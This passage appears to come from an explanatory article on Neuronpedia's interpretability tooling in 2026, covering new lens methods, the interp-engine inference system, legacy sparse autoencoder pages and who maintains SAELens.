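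An improved version, the J++ lens, followed in October, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. The November post returned to neurons, the site's original subject, with 8.6 million of them from nine models (the site's documentation counts ten) and 1.3 million community explanations. It also introduced ICA Lens. This is presumably the toolkit of the same name, which its developers advertise as a way to interpret models "without training another dictionary". *ICA Lens* describes a search for directions along which activations don't follow a bell curve. Activations along a random direction usually come close to a bell curve, but those along a direction that responds only to certain words or topics don't.

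Researchers continued to work on SAEs. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, and describes SAEs as a valuable tool. Neuronpedia is now a site for interpretability methods in general, including SAEs.

### New software for running the models

The newer methods also need access to a model's activations, so Neuronpedia still has to handle models that use different names for the same hook point. In January 2026 it was using nnsight for several models, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A companion library, nnterp, made hook points easier to find across models.

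By the end of August, Decode had written its own replacement, interp-engine. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) says the system runs all of the live site's model work, including steering, circuit tracing and the Jacobian lens. Its 34 standard hook points let a researcher request the same kind of activation from models ranging from GPT-2 to Gemma 4 without looking up each model's internal names. A diagram shows where each hook point is.

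The engine builds on vLLM, software that companies use to run language models quickly. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library on DeepSeek V4 Flash. In his demonstration of the Jacobian lens on the same model, a single generation finished about seven times faster. Both figures can be right because throughput counts all the work the system completes when it handles many requests together. Both are Decode's own measurements, and the speed will vary with the model and the hardware.

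Decode also compared the engine's outputs with those of other software on more than 50 models, and published the scripts so that others can repeat the tests. It found incorrect outputs in other engines and helped fix some of them. This testing may matter more to SAE users than the engine's speed, because an SAE depends on correct activations.

The engine doesn't repair old dictionaries automatically. For example, Bloom's settings still use a TransformerLens hook name, so someone has to match that name to the right one of the 34 points and check whether TransformerLens had re-centred the activations during training.

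### The older pages are still online

Neuronpedia kept its old SAE releases as it added other tools. In October 2026 its front page still listed Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries, the Pythia set, Kissane and Krzyzanowski's attention SAEs, and the GPT-2 dictionaries from OpenAI and Apollo. They were near the bottom of a long list that began with the Jacobian lens. The Pythia and attention releases were still labeled "Under Peer Review" about two years after they came out.

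The page for one of Bloom's dictionaries, *6-RES-JB*, was online in May 2026 with its settings and a link explaining how to load it, so many links in old papers probably still work. Live tools have been harder to keep running. Neuronpedia ran more than 20 models live in June 2026, while its front page listed 40 in October. Lin and Chanin polled users on which models they cared about most to help the team decide where to focus.

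The front page also advertises a search of 50 million latents, fewer than Gemma Scope 2 alone should have. Either the number is old or the search leaves many latents out. The only service that Decode clearly shut down was a minor one, an AI-generated podcast of its blog posts. Decode stopped making it in May because it took time and confused people.

### Who maintains the tools

In February 2026 SourcePulse listed the same four maintainers for SAELens as in 2025 and counted 22 pull requests in the previous 30 days. The work was probably less evenly shared than this list suggests. A month earlier, Decode had described the library as "actively developed by David Chanin". The package is on Chanin's PyPI account, and DepScope shows only one maintainer there. PyPI lists the people who can publish new versions, so others may still review and write code.

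Chanin also trained many of the new dictionaries on Neuronpedia, connected other people's dictionaries to the site, and built SynthSAEBench. Lin wrote or co-wrote all the Neuronpedia posts described above. Hanna kept `circuit-tracer` up to date. If Chanin stopped contributing, the code would remain public, but loaders for new formats would probably take longer to arrive.

More outsiders were contributing by July, when Lin and Chanin reported a "surge" of community work on SAELens and thanked four people by username. They gave no total. The number of contributors had risen from 50 to 58 over the whole of 2025, so four newcomers in a few months would be a clearly faster rate, though some of the four may have contributed before.

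AI coding tools may be part of the reason. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna wrote in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that building an interpretability tool often costs only "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". The resulting tools were hard to find, and nobody had organised them. Decode used AI assistance to build interp-engine, and Chanin let Claude try to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench by itself. When Lin and Chanin asked for help, they were less keen on people pasting the request into a chatbot and sending back whatever it produced.

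Decode's answer to the search problem is Interpretability Explorer, a public map of tools, papers and replications that anyone can add to. It could go out of date like the earlier lists of SAE repositories, since it also depends on people submitting and checking entries. Lin and colleagues featured other projects alongside it, including Davide Zani's InterpKit, which packs common experiments into single commands. One line can load GPT-2, create a steering vector from two contrasting words, and compare the model's normal output with the steered version. By July Zani had added a local interface for most of its functions, so people could use them without the command line.
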